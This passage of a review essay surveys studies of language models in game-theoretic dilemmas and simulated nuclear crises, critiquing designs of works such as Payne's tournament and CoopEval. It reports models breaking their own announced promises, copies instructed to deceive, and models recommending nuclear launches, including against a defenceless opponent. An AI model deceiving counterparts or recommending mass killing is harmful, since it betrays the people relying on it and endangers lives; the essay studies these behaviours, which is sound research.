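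According to research reviewed in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), communication is one of the strongest supports for cooperation among people. It helps partly by letting them repair a breakdown. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found the same in copies of Gemma that had no instruction to be kind or deceptive. After both players had been hostile, the chance that a copy would return to cooperation rose from 9% without messages to 22% with them. In Chupilkin's game, players cannot repair cooperation after the first attack.

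Messages also reduced the share of wars in which both agents attacked, from 52% to 21%. Chupilkin suggests that communication is especially good at preventing mutual first strikes. But this share would also fall if messages simply made each agent less likely to attack. If the agents had chosen independently at the lower attack rates, both would have attacked in about 12 wars, and they did so in seven. With so few cases, the difference is weak evidence for a special effect on mutual attacks.

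### The promise to announce an attack

GPT-5 used the channel to propose rules. In one game, it promised never to attack without first announcing "ATTACK NEXT ROUND". In another, it suggested that an agent that wanted to end the game should say so one turn ahead, so that both could attack together. If both agents kept such a rule, neither would have to fear a surprise attack, so neither would have a reason to attack preemptively.

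However, an agent that wants to attack has no reason to follow the rule. If it announces the attack, the other agent reads the warning and attacks in the same round, and both get the third-best outcome. If it attacks without warning, it gets the best outcome, and the other agent cannot punish the broken promise because the attack ends the game. The rule therefore protects an agent only from a partner that would keep a promise even when breaking it would bring that partner a better outcome.

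Language models often break promises in those circumstances. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, a public announcement of what they would do in a game, then let them choose their moves in private. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases. In games with two possible moves, they did so more than 70% of the time when they could gain from it. The researchers wrote the announcements, and models might keep promises more often if they wrote them themselves, although Shi and colleagues doubt it. The deceptive copies of Gemma wrote their own promises and broke 84% of those to cooperate, but they were following instructions to mislead.

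In the strategy game of *Age of LLM* (2026), models could send each other free messages while they built armies and missile silos. They announced 41% of the tanks they produced but only 22% of their attacks and 14% of their silos, so the messages usually gave opponents no warning of an attack or a silo. The models may have been hiding the silos, or they may have had other things to write about on those turns.

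GPT-5 also argued openly for attack or preemption in almost half of its public messages in Chupilkin's experiment. In one game, it wrote that attacking was dominant and that it was attacking now. A message sent along with an attack could not warn the other agent, because the game ended before that agent could read it.

### How far the results reach

Chupilkin checked the results in three ways, first by looking at each model separately. Adding an agent or a known end made war more common for every model. Messages never made war more common, but they made no difference to Sonnet and prevented only one war between copies of GPT-5. Second, Chupilkin dropped each model in turn, which left the order of the four versions unchanged. Third, Chupilkin ran a regression that allowed for differences between models. In the regression, a third agent raised the war rate by 16.3 percentage points, a known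 end raised it by 35, and messages lowered it by 22.5, with standard errors of about 5. Every model played every version equally often, so these estimates equal the simple differences between the war rates, and the regression adds a measure of their precision but no independent support.

None of these checks varied the wording of the prompt. Chupilkin argues that nobody could sample from all possible prompts, and that even a small change of wording might create a different game. This is a fair objection to demanding identical results from every prompt, but researchers still need to try a few prompts that mean the same thing. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. They described the player to GPT-5.2 as a strategic agent that wants to maximize its payoff, and changed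 only the layout of the description, from prose to a list or a table. Cooperation changed by as much as 76 percentage points. The same change moved another model's cooperation by only one point, so how much a finding depends on the prompt's layout may vary by model.

Chupilkin left numbers out of the prompt to avoid results that depended on an arbitrary scale. The concern was reasonable, since *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that models changed how often they cooperated when researchers multiplied every payoff by the same number, which leaves the game's incentives unchanged. But without numbers, nobody can work out whether an attack in round nine was a mistake, or how much fear would have justified one in round one.

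Results for one ranking of payoffs may not carry over to another either. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave models one-off dilemmas about high-stakes uses of AI. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 59% of the prisoner's dilemmas but only 31% of the stag hunts, or assurance games, while Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 18% of the prisoner's dilemmas and 85% of the stag hunts. Making a lone attack less profitable, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, might therefore make one model less likely to attack but not another.

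Chupilkin's game also cannot separate fear from greed as motives for attacking, because an attacker can gain by surprising a peaceful agent. Giving language models a harmless opponent, as in the preemptive strike game with people, would show whether the models, like people, attack mainly out of fear.

The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini in Chupilkin's experiment are a poor guide to how their successors will behave. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50% with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8% with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% with Gemini 3 Flash.

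Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Chupilkin's experiment. The nearest experiments let play continue after a hostile move, and in some of them the models were much more peaceful. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that did not know how long a prisoner's dilemma would last cooperated about nine times in ten through all 15 rounds. Those models could respond to a hostile move in the next round, whereas Chupilkin's agents could neither respond to an attack nor safely withdraw. An agent that feared an attack could only attack first or wait and risk being attacked.

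## Language models that can leave, punish or sign contracts

In other experiments, language models can retaliate or leave, which Chupilkin's agents could not do. Most of these experiments use a repeated prisoner's dilemma or a similar game, where the hostile move is called *defecting*. Play continues after a defection, so the victim can defect in return and, in some versions, leave.

### A tournament with an exit

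In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025), six copies of a model played a tournament with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After any round, either player could end the match and move on to the next opponent. Each player also had a limited total number of rounds, too few to play every match to its full length.

Leaving therefore earned no points in itself, but it saved rounds for later opponents. A player facing a constant defector gets 1 point a round by staying and defecting too. If it leaves and spends those rounds with a cooperative opponent, it gets 3 a round. If the later opponents also always defect, it gains nothing by leaving.

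This exit also came too late to avoid the first attack, because a player could use it only after a round ended. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025), players can leave earlier. They choose simultaneously whether to cooperate, defect or leave, and if either leaves, both get a fixed payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. A player who fears an attack can therefore avoid it by leaving. In Tonini and Galke's tournament, leaving works more like retaliation, since it can only deprive a defector of later gains.

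The tournament had three versions. In the first, each player met all the others and tried to maximize its own score. In the second, two teams of three competed, and players met only members of the other team. In the third, players met everybody and sought high scores for both their team and themselves. The table gives the share of cooperative choices, with the share in the opening rounds of matches in parentheses.

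| Model | Individual play | Team rivalry only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% (27%) | 23% (26%) | 32% (39%) |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% (29%) | 13% (29%) | 43% (43%) |
| Cogito 14B | 50% (61%) | 59% (71%) | 55% (65%) |

Tonini and Galke mainly studied team rivalry, which seems to have made Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperate more with their own teammates. Cogito cooperated most but did worst on questions about the game, so its cooperation may not have been a strategy. The opening rounds are more relevant to first strikes. When Qwen3 and Phi-4 played for themselves, they defected in over 70% of opening rounds, even though the opponent could retaliate or leave.

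The tournament can't show whether the option to leave made this better or worse, because players could leave in all three versions. Tonini and Galke also did not report scores or how often a player exploited an opponent and then left.

*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with the same limitation. Eight agents played 16 rounds in a network. A cooperating agent paid 5 cents for each of its partners, and each partner received 10 cents. After each round, agents could drop a partner or add one, knowing what that agent had just done. Copies of Mistral and Llama 3, which cooperated at least 86% of the time, tended to gain links, while groups of the less cooperative Gemma 3 lost them. Models abandoning defectors would produce this pattern, but these were small, older models, and no group had to keep its partners.

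### When leaving disciplines a defector

Theoretical results on exit are clearer. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) models a large population in which anyone can leave a partner after any round and find another. New partners know nothing about each other's past.

Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 3, so each player gets 2 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If everyone else cooperates with new partners from the start, a player who defects and leaves at once gets 3 in every round, more than the cooperators get, and nobody ever punishes it. Graser and colleagues therefore find no equilibrium in which everybody cooperates from the first round.

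Cooperation can survive if partners both defect in the first round and cooperate afterwards only when neither has left. With an 80% chance that a pair survives each round, players who follow this rule average 1.6 a round. A cheat averages only about 1.33, because it has to go through a worthless round with each new partner before it can exploit that partner.

How well leaving punishes a defector also depends on which other partners are available. When cooperators leave defectors but stay with each other, the pool of available partners fills up with defectors, so a defector mostly finds other defectors. If defectors are rare, leaving is a weaker punishment than staying and defecting permanently, because leaving frees the defector to look for another victim, whereas staying ties it to a partner it can no longer exploit.

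Graser and colleagues simulated evolving populations of simple strategies over a wide range of payoffs and breakup rates. With the option to leave, average cooperation was 42% higher than without it, and populations escaped universal defection faster. The percentage depends on the range they chose, but in their main comparison the option to leave never reduced average cooperation. The simulations show how this option can affect cooperation as strategies evolve, but not how a language model will use it.

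Tonini and Galke's tournament limited the number of opponents each player could meet. A player with five opponents could earn at most 25 by defecting once against each and leaving. If it had, say, 30 rounds to play, it could earn 90 by cooperating throughout with willing partners. It could earn 100 by cooperating with each partner for five rounds, defecting in the sixth and then leaving. When partners are limited, a player therefore has less reason to defect immediately, but it can still gain by defecting just before it leaves.

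### Retaliation, mediators and contracts

Retaliation deters an attack only if the victim would otherwise have cooperated, and models differ greatly in how often they would. Affonso measured how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated or defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after defection, and Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 84% and 0.3% of the time, so an opponent of either had a lot to lose by defecting. GPT-5 Nano cooperated about 2% of the time after cooperation and 1% after defection, so its opponent had almost nothing to lose. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated slightly more often after defection than after cooperation.

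Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared retaliation with other ways to make defection unprofitable. They tested six models in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and told each model to maximize its own points. Besides a single round with no help, the models played under four arrangements:

- *Repetition*: the same two players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round.
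- *Reputation*: players change partners every round but can see what a new partner did recently.
- *Mediation*: players may let a mediator choose for them, according to a plan that everyone can read in advance.
- *Contracts*: players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The table shows how these arrangements can change the payoff from defecting first in the prisoner's dilemma. It assumes the other side begins by cooperating or, under mediation, lets the mediator choose for it.

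| Arrangement | Cooperate | Defect first |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 2 | 3 |
| Repetition, if the partner defects ever after | 10 | 7 |
| Reputation, if all later partners punish | 10 | 7 |
| Reputation, if no later partner punishes | 10 | 15 |
| Mediator that defects for its client if the other player stays out | 2 | 1 |
| Contract under which a lone defector pays its victim 2 | 2 | 1 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four arrangements can support full cooperation among self-interested players. For repetition and reputation, the proof assumes that further rounds are likely enough. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the proof does not show which outcome models will reach.

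Without help, the recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned at length before answering. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The next table gives each model's average payoff over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The reputation column is for the simpler version, in which players saw only a partner's own record.

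| Model | Single round | Repetition | Reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
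| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

These scores are payoffs, not rates of cooperation. Gemini could score above 1 with contracts because others paid it, and Claude scored lower partly because it was sometimes too generous to models that defected.

Changing partners nearly halved the benefit of repetition. Models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, but they also trusted a partner with a cooperative record less than one with no record, so good behaviour brought little benefit. Showing more of the history, including how a partner's earlier partners had behaved, lowered the average further, to 0.23. This weakens exit as a form of discipline, because a defector who moves on is deterred only if strangers treat it differently from a cooperator.

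Mediation and contracts worked better, even though the models had to design them. Each model proposed a mediator or a contract, and the players voted on which to use. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did. One sound proposal was often enough, since all the players could adopt it. GPT-4o did badly under mediation partly because it often refused to let the mediator choose for it, even when it would have gained from this.

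Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs became more common. The average payoff fell to 0.02 when the game had no added mechanism, but rose to at least 0.99 with repetition, mediation or contracts. Competition between models therefore need not reward first strikes if the rules make striking unprofitable.

Sanctions can still fail to reach the least cooperative models when participation is voluntary. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models in a repeated game about contributing to a common fund could choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Models that became more cooperative quickly joined the group with sanctions, while those that contributed less and less tended to leave it.

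### High-stakes stories

Whether recent models defect in single-round dilemmas depends on how researchers present the dilemma. Cobben and colleagues used stories about dangerous uses of AI instead of bare payoffs. They started with more than 1,600 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 that involved strategic interaction, matched them to six types of two-player game, and wrote and graded the scenarios. Of the 1,816 scenarios, 1,535 passed. Two people independently classified a sample of 30 and agreed on the type of game for 26.

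In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. Across all scenarios, 15 models playing against copies of themselves reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61% of the time. The table gives this rate for some of the models.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | All six games |
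|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 72% | 90% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 31% | 79% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% | 35% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% | 77% | 61% |

Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Grok did badly even in the stag hunt, where a player's only good reason to defect is doubt about the other side. All three did much better in chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. That pattern fits deterrence, since the models held back more when mutual attack would be disastrous.

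Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the jointly best outcome in three quarters of these prisoner's dilemmas, yet it almost always defected in *CoopEval*'s single-round games. The difference probably comes from the stories and from *CoopEval*'s instruction to maximize points. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoffs to their prisoner's dilemma and chicken stories, the rate of jointly best choices fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models chose the self-interested move in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas.

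Cobben and colleagues also tested five remedies on six models by describing each one in the prompt. A trusted mediator that privately recommended a move to each player raised the rate of jointly best choices by 31 percentage points, from a baseline of 62%. Contracts raised it by only three. Contracts worked best in *CoopEval*, but there the models could design payments that changed the payoffs, and the software enforced them. In Cobben and colleagues' test, the contracts fixed the players' moves in advance, and the models only read about them.

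Contracts and messages made mutual defection, the worst outcome in chicken, more common. It rose from 6% of games to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages. Models often pressed ahead when they learned that the other side would give way, which led to mutual defection when both did so. Reassurance that would calm a player in a stag hunt can therefore encourage an attack in chicken.

### Raising the stakes

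A large first-mover gain should make restraint harder, but existing work on payoff size does not test this directly. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* multiplied every penalty in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Grok 4.20 cooperated 27% of the time at one scale and 91% at another, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 37% and 45%. Cooperation changed most where the penalties were fractions. Raising them from ordinary numbers to thousands had no consistent effect across models.

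These results provide little evidence about first-mover gains, because the gain from defecting grew in exact proportion to the later losses from retaliation. To isolate those gains, researchers would have to raise only the lone defector's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, peace requires at least a 50% chance of a further round, and raising the 5 to 6 increases that minimum to 60%.

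### An attack that nobody can answer

In all these repeated games, the victim of a defection can still respond, so the experiments test retaliation and withdrawal but not a disabling strike. The last round of Affonso's repeated games comes closest, but there the victim loses only that round rather than a long future, and the attacker has no future gains.

Of the arrangements in *CoopEval*, repetition would fail against a disabling strike because it relies on the victim to punish the attacker. Mediators and contracts could still work. A mediator can respond in the same move, and a contract can impose a payment even if the victim does not survive to collect it. But both need an enforcer that the attacker cannot disable, and *CoopEval*'s software guaranteed one.

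Researchers could test a disabling strike by adding a random draw to a repeated game. In each round, an agent would wait, strike or, in some versions, leave. A strike would have a stated probability of removing the victim from all later rounds. The table shows what an agent should do if it cares only about its average payoff over a long game. It uses the payoffs from the earlier example in which a strike may not disable its victim, and leaving safely is worth 2 a round.

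| Chance that a strike disables | No exit | Safe exit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | wait | wait if the expected chance of attack is below 50%, otherwise leave |
| 0.4 | wait if the expected chance of attack is below 50%, otherwise strike | wait if it is below 42%, otherwise leave |
| 0.9 | strike | strike if it is below 72%, otherwise leave |

The middle row would be the best test of whether models strike to avoid being struck first. If they do, many should leave instead when given a safe exit. In the bottom row, an exit might prevent a war but would not restore cooperation, because each agent would gain by striking a partner that waited.

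The agents would have to state how likely they thought an attack was, because most of the predictions depend on that estimate. Some agents should face an opponent that can retaliate but cannot strike first. If they still struck when the chance of disabling the opponent was only 0.4, neither fear nor gain would explain the choice. Other agents should be able to leave, but without protection from an attack in the same round, which ought to bring back strikes made out of fear.

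Another version could send departing agents to new partners instead of paying them a fixed amount. An agent whose attack failed could then leave before its victim retaliated, so the option to leave would protect aggressors as well as agents that fear an attack.

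## Language models in military crises

Chupilkin's prompt listed the moves in the game and ranked the outcomes. In a simulated military crisis, the prompt instead describes leaders, arsenals and a dispute, and the model has to infer what an attack would gain. Early simulations used much weaker models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put several models in charge of fictional nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and in no reliable pattern, and in rare cases an arms race ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

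### A tournament between two nuclear powers

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. One country, Alpha, had the stronger nuclear arsenal, while the other, Beta, had the stronger conventional forces.

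In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides acted at the same time, and a signal reached the opponent only in the next turn, so it could not warn of an attack made in the same turn. Chupilkin's messages had the same limitation.

The models chose from 30 actions, which they saw as descriptions without numbers. Payne gave each action a score for how forceful it was.

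| Kind of action | Number of options | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving ground | 8 | −95 to −5 | complete surrender |
| Returning to pre-crisis positions | 1 | 0 | |
| Diplomatic, economic or conventional pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 | sanctions, full-scale assault |
| Nuclear signals, threats and limited use | 5 | 125 to 450 | one tactical nuclear strike |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | several tactical strikes, final warning |
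| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1,000 | attack on the capital and cities |

Each turn, the side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. A side won the game by leading by five points. Fighting wore down both sides' forces. If both sides chose strategic nuclear war in the same turn, the game ended in mutual destruction. Any nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made it one to three steps more forceful, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was unintended.

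In Payne's game, only "territory" decides the winner, and it stands for any advantage that one side gains at the other's expense. This leaves very little room for a bargain between models playing to win, because no compromise can leave both better off.

### A briefing that recommends striking first

One of the seven scenarios built Schelling's reciprocal fear into the prompt. Each leader read that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and might launch within hours. According to the briefing, striking first would probably let a side survive and dominate, while hesitating meant annihilation, so a leader who believed it had every reason to attack at once.

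The software did not carry out this threat, so the attack each side feared would come only if the other model chose it. If neither side had won by the deadline at turn 15, the side with more territory won.

Claude, playing against Gemini, began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. It reasoned that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could cause the nuclear exchange it wanted to prevent. The prompt was inconsistent on this point. According to the scenario, the intelligence agencies had high confidence in their warning, but Alpha's general profile listed its knowledge of the opponent as only moderate. Gemini responded to Claude's patience by de-escalating. Claude then gradually increased the pressure and won.

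Gemini behaved very differently against GPT-5.2. By turn four it had chosen strategic nuclear war, the only time in the tournament that a model did so deliberately. It argued that the chance to act preemptively was disappearing and that GPT-5.2's repeated warnings hid its final preparations. By Gemini's own account, GPT-5.2 was already using nuclear weapons on a smaller scale, so this was not a first strike.

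GPT-5.2 played this scenario twice with an enforced deadline and won once. In one of those games it chose a final nuclear warning, and an accident turned the warning into all-out war. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier runs without an enforced deadline, even though the prompt said survival required a preemptive attack.

These games show that the same frightening briefing can lead to different choices. Claude questioned whether an attack was really coming, while Gemini treated its opponent's behaviour as confirmation of the warning. There are too few games to establish how any of these models usually responds to such a briefing.

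### Did the aggressor have an advantage?

The prompts always made Alpha the aggressor and Beta the defender. The aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models, or 56%. Payne describes this as a modest but consistent first-mover advantage.

Eighteen games are far too few to support that description. The aggressor won ten games to eight, and if the two roles were equally strong, it would win ten or more about 41% of the time. The data are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about a third to three quarters. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 56% from 50% would take roughly 600 games.

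The larger problem is that both sides moved simultaneously, so the aggressor did not move first. More games of the same kind would not solve this. "Aggressor" was a role described in the prompt, and Alpha, which had that role, also had the stronger nuclear arsenal in every game, so nobody can separate the effect of the role from the effect of the weapons.

Accidents may also explain some of the success of Alpha, the aggressor. Alpha had accidents in 34 of the 46 turns in which any occurred, because it took nuclear-level actions more often. Under the rules, an accident made an action more forceful, and more forceful actions gained territory.

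A better test would record which side attacked first and how often that side won. Even this could mislead, because a side may attack when it is already losing, as several models did. To measure the value of moving first, researchers would have to assign the first move at random, swap the arsenals between games and use the same model on both sides.

### Deadlines and attacks that come too late to answer

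Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew. The table leaves out games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

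GPT-5.2 changed the most. The median score of its most forceful action in a game rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning). In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It reasoned that it had no more turns in which to recover, used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

The incentive to attack in a known last round is even stronger here than in the abstract games, because the territorial balance on the last turn decides the contest. A successful attack on that turn has the same effect as a disabling strike, even if the victim still has all its missiles. But this last-turn incentive cannot be the whole explanation, because half of the deadline games ended more than two turns early.

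One of GPT-5.2's late attacks also shows why public signals gave so little protection. In a scenario about the survival of its government, it held back for 18 turns and then chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into strategic nuclear war. (Some of the paper's footnotes list all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice, but the main text attributes both cases of all-out war involving GPT-5.2 to accidents.) Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 had exploited its reputation for restraint. But its signal that turn matched the level of force it chose. Gemini expected a conventional offensive and could not see the signal before choosing its own move.

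GPT-5.2's reversal is better evidence of a deadline effect than the 56% figure is. If deadlines made no difference, there would be only about a 3% chance that all six of its wins came in its eight deadline games. Claude's decline is not separate evidence, because three of its four losses were to GPT-5.2.

The deadline may not explain the difference between the two groups of games. The scenarios with deadlines also involved threats of annihilation, the overthrow of the government or the loss of an entire resource, while those without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate time pressure from the rest of the story. The earlier runs of the first-strike scenario come closer to separating them, but Payne gives no tally for those runs.

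### Why no model gave ground

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The least forceful action any model took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of all choices. In *Shall we play a game?*, a short summary of the study, Payne (2026) calls the lack of concessions perhaps the most alarming result. The full paper suggests that training may make concessions harder to learn than escalation, or that models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

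A simpler explanation is that the rules penalized backing down. A side that backed down lost territory to any opponent that did not, and got nothing in return. Several prompts also warned that backing down would encourage other rivals or drive away allies. A state that pulled back was still in danger, since it stayed in the game and the opponent could keep attacking. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would take a safe exit with a decent fallback payoff.

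The ability to retaliate did not keep the peace either. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action, a category that includes signals and threats. Payne does not report how often they de-escalated after other actions, so it is unclear whether nuclear threats had any calming effect. Retaliation was also a weaker deterrent than it would be in reality, because deaths did not count in the score and a side that lost much of its army could still win on territory.

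Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games and made matters worse. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompt had raised the possibility. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression, so the accidents had much the same effect as the fallible warning system in Schelling's model.

### Models that found a way out

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected similar escalation in their own war game. Their AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed nations in a long-running border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words.

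In the first test, the players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. In the third test, Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

The new weapons in the second test could create fear on both sides. Blue might worry about an attack, and Red might worry that Blue would attack before the weapons changed the balance. Neither fear led to war. In the third test, Red's objective gave it a motive to attack for gain and in effect required it to reject a compromise. Each test was run only a few times, so the difference in outcomes could be due to chance.

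At least three explanations could account for the contrast with Payne's tournament:

- *Training text.* Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom League and Dawson quote, argue that models learn from a body of writing full of coercion and deterrence theory, with much less about de-escalation.
- *Stated goals.* League and Dawson suggest that models escalate when the game gives them an objective that calls for it.
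- *Menus of moves.* Payne's models chose from a list in which 21 of 30 options were more forceful than returning to pre-crisis positions. A list keeps nuclear weapons in view, whereas a model writing its own moves has to think of using them.

League and Dawson's tests rule out the simplest versions of two of these explanations. Training text cannot explain on its own why the third test differed from the first two, although it might explain why Red turned to nuclear weapons to achieve its goal. A menu is not necessary for nuclear use, since the players in the third test had none. A menu might still cause escalation when players have no stated goal, which none of the three tests examined.

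Researchers could tell the explanations apart by changing one feature of a game at a time. The table shows the results to expect if each explanation is the main cause of nuclear use.

| Change to a game with a goal and a menu | Training text | Stated goals | Menu of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the goal | still common | becomes rare | still common |
| Let models write their own moves | still common | still common | becomes rare |
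| Use a model trained on different text | becomes rare | still common | still common |

The causes may also act together, so the best experiment would test every combination of them. It should also vary the scoring rule, since Payne's models might have escalated because forceful actions won territory, regardless of the goals in their prompts.

### How steady are the answers?

The number of runs such an experiment needs depends on how often a model changes its answer to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. In 76 of them, a model had to advise a nuclear-armed state on how far to escalate. It could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of each question five times, with the options in random order.

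The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, but did so in only 1.9% of its answers. It was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

These figures seem to conflict with Payne's finding that 95% of games included tactical nuclear use, partly because that finding counts games instead of decisions. The two sides together made about 31 choices in an average tournament game. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of all games would include nuclear use. Payne also counts every action with a score of 450 or more as nuclear use, including threatening cities without firing a weapon.

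All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts in the benchmark. A tournament of 21 games across seven scenarios and three models could therefore come out quite differently if it were repeated. This is another reason to distrust small differences such as the aggressor's 56%.

Jensen and colleagues also tested two changes that bear on the causes of escalation. The first added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models.

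The second change was to the country the models advised, while the situation and the list of options stayed the same. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, so they were probably drawing on what they had learned about that country. This supports the training-text explanation, although Jensen and colleagues note that giving different countries different advice may sometimes be reasonable.

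### A defenceless opponent and the language of the prompt

Payne's models usually faced an opponent that could respond, but in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* the opponent had no nuclear weapons, and the prompt ruled out retaliation for a launch on the last turn. The prompt also specified that the country's leaders expected to win. Launching guaranteed victory, and neither retaliation nor future dealings gave the model a reason to hold back.

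In the study's three scenarios, the adviser's country was losing, level with the other side, or already certain to win without a launch. The table gives, for English and Japanese, the share of 30 answers that recommended a launch.

| Model | Losing: English | Losing: Japanese | Level: English | Level: Japanese | Winning: English | Winning: Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
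| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 90% | 93% | 17% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 97% | 88% | 97% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

GPT-5.2 recommended destroying a defenceless opponent almost every time, even when its side had already won. In Payne's games without a deadline, the same model rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every match against another model. The two studies differ in many ways, but the contrast fits the idea that GPT-5.2 holds back when it expects the opponent to have another turn to respond. When told to win and given the means to do so safely, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 also recommended a launch at least 83% of the time in every scenario and language.

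The Claude models and Gemini Pro 3.1 held back more often in Japanese in at least some scenarios. The goal and the available options were the same in both languages, which suggests the difference came from what the models had learned from text in each language. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised the side that was already winning and was told explicitly which language to reason in.

| Language of the prompt | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
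|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

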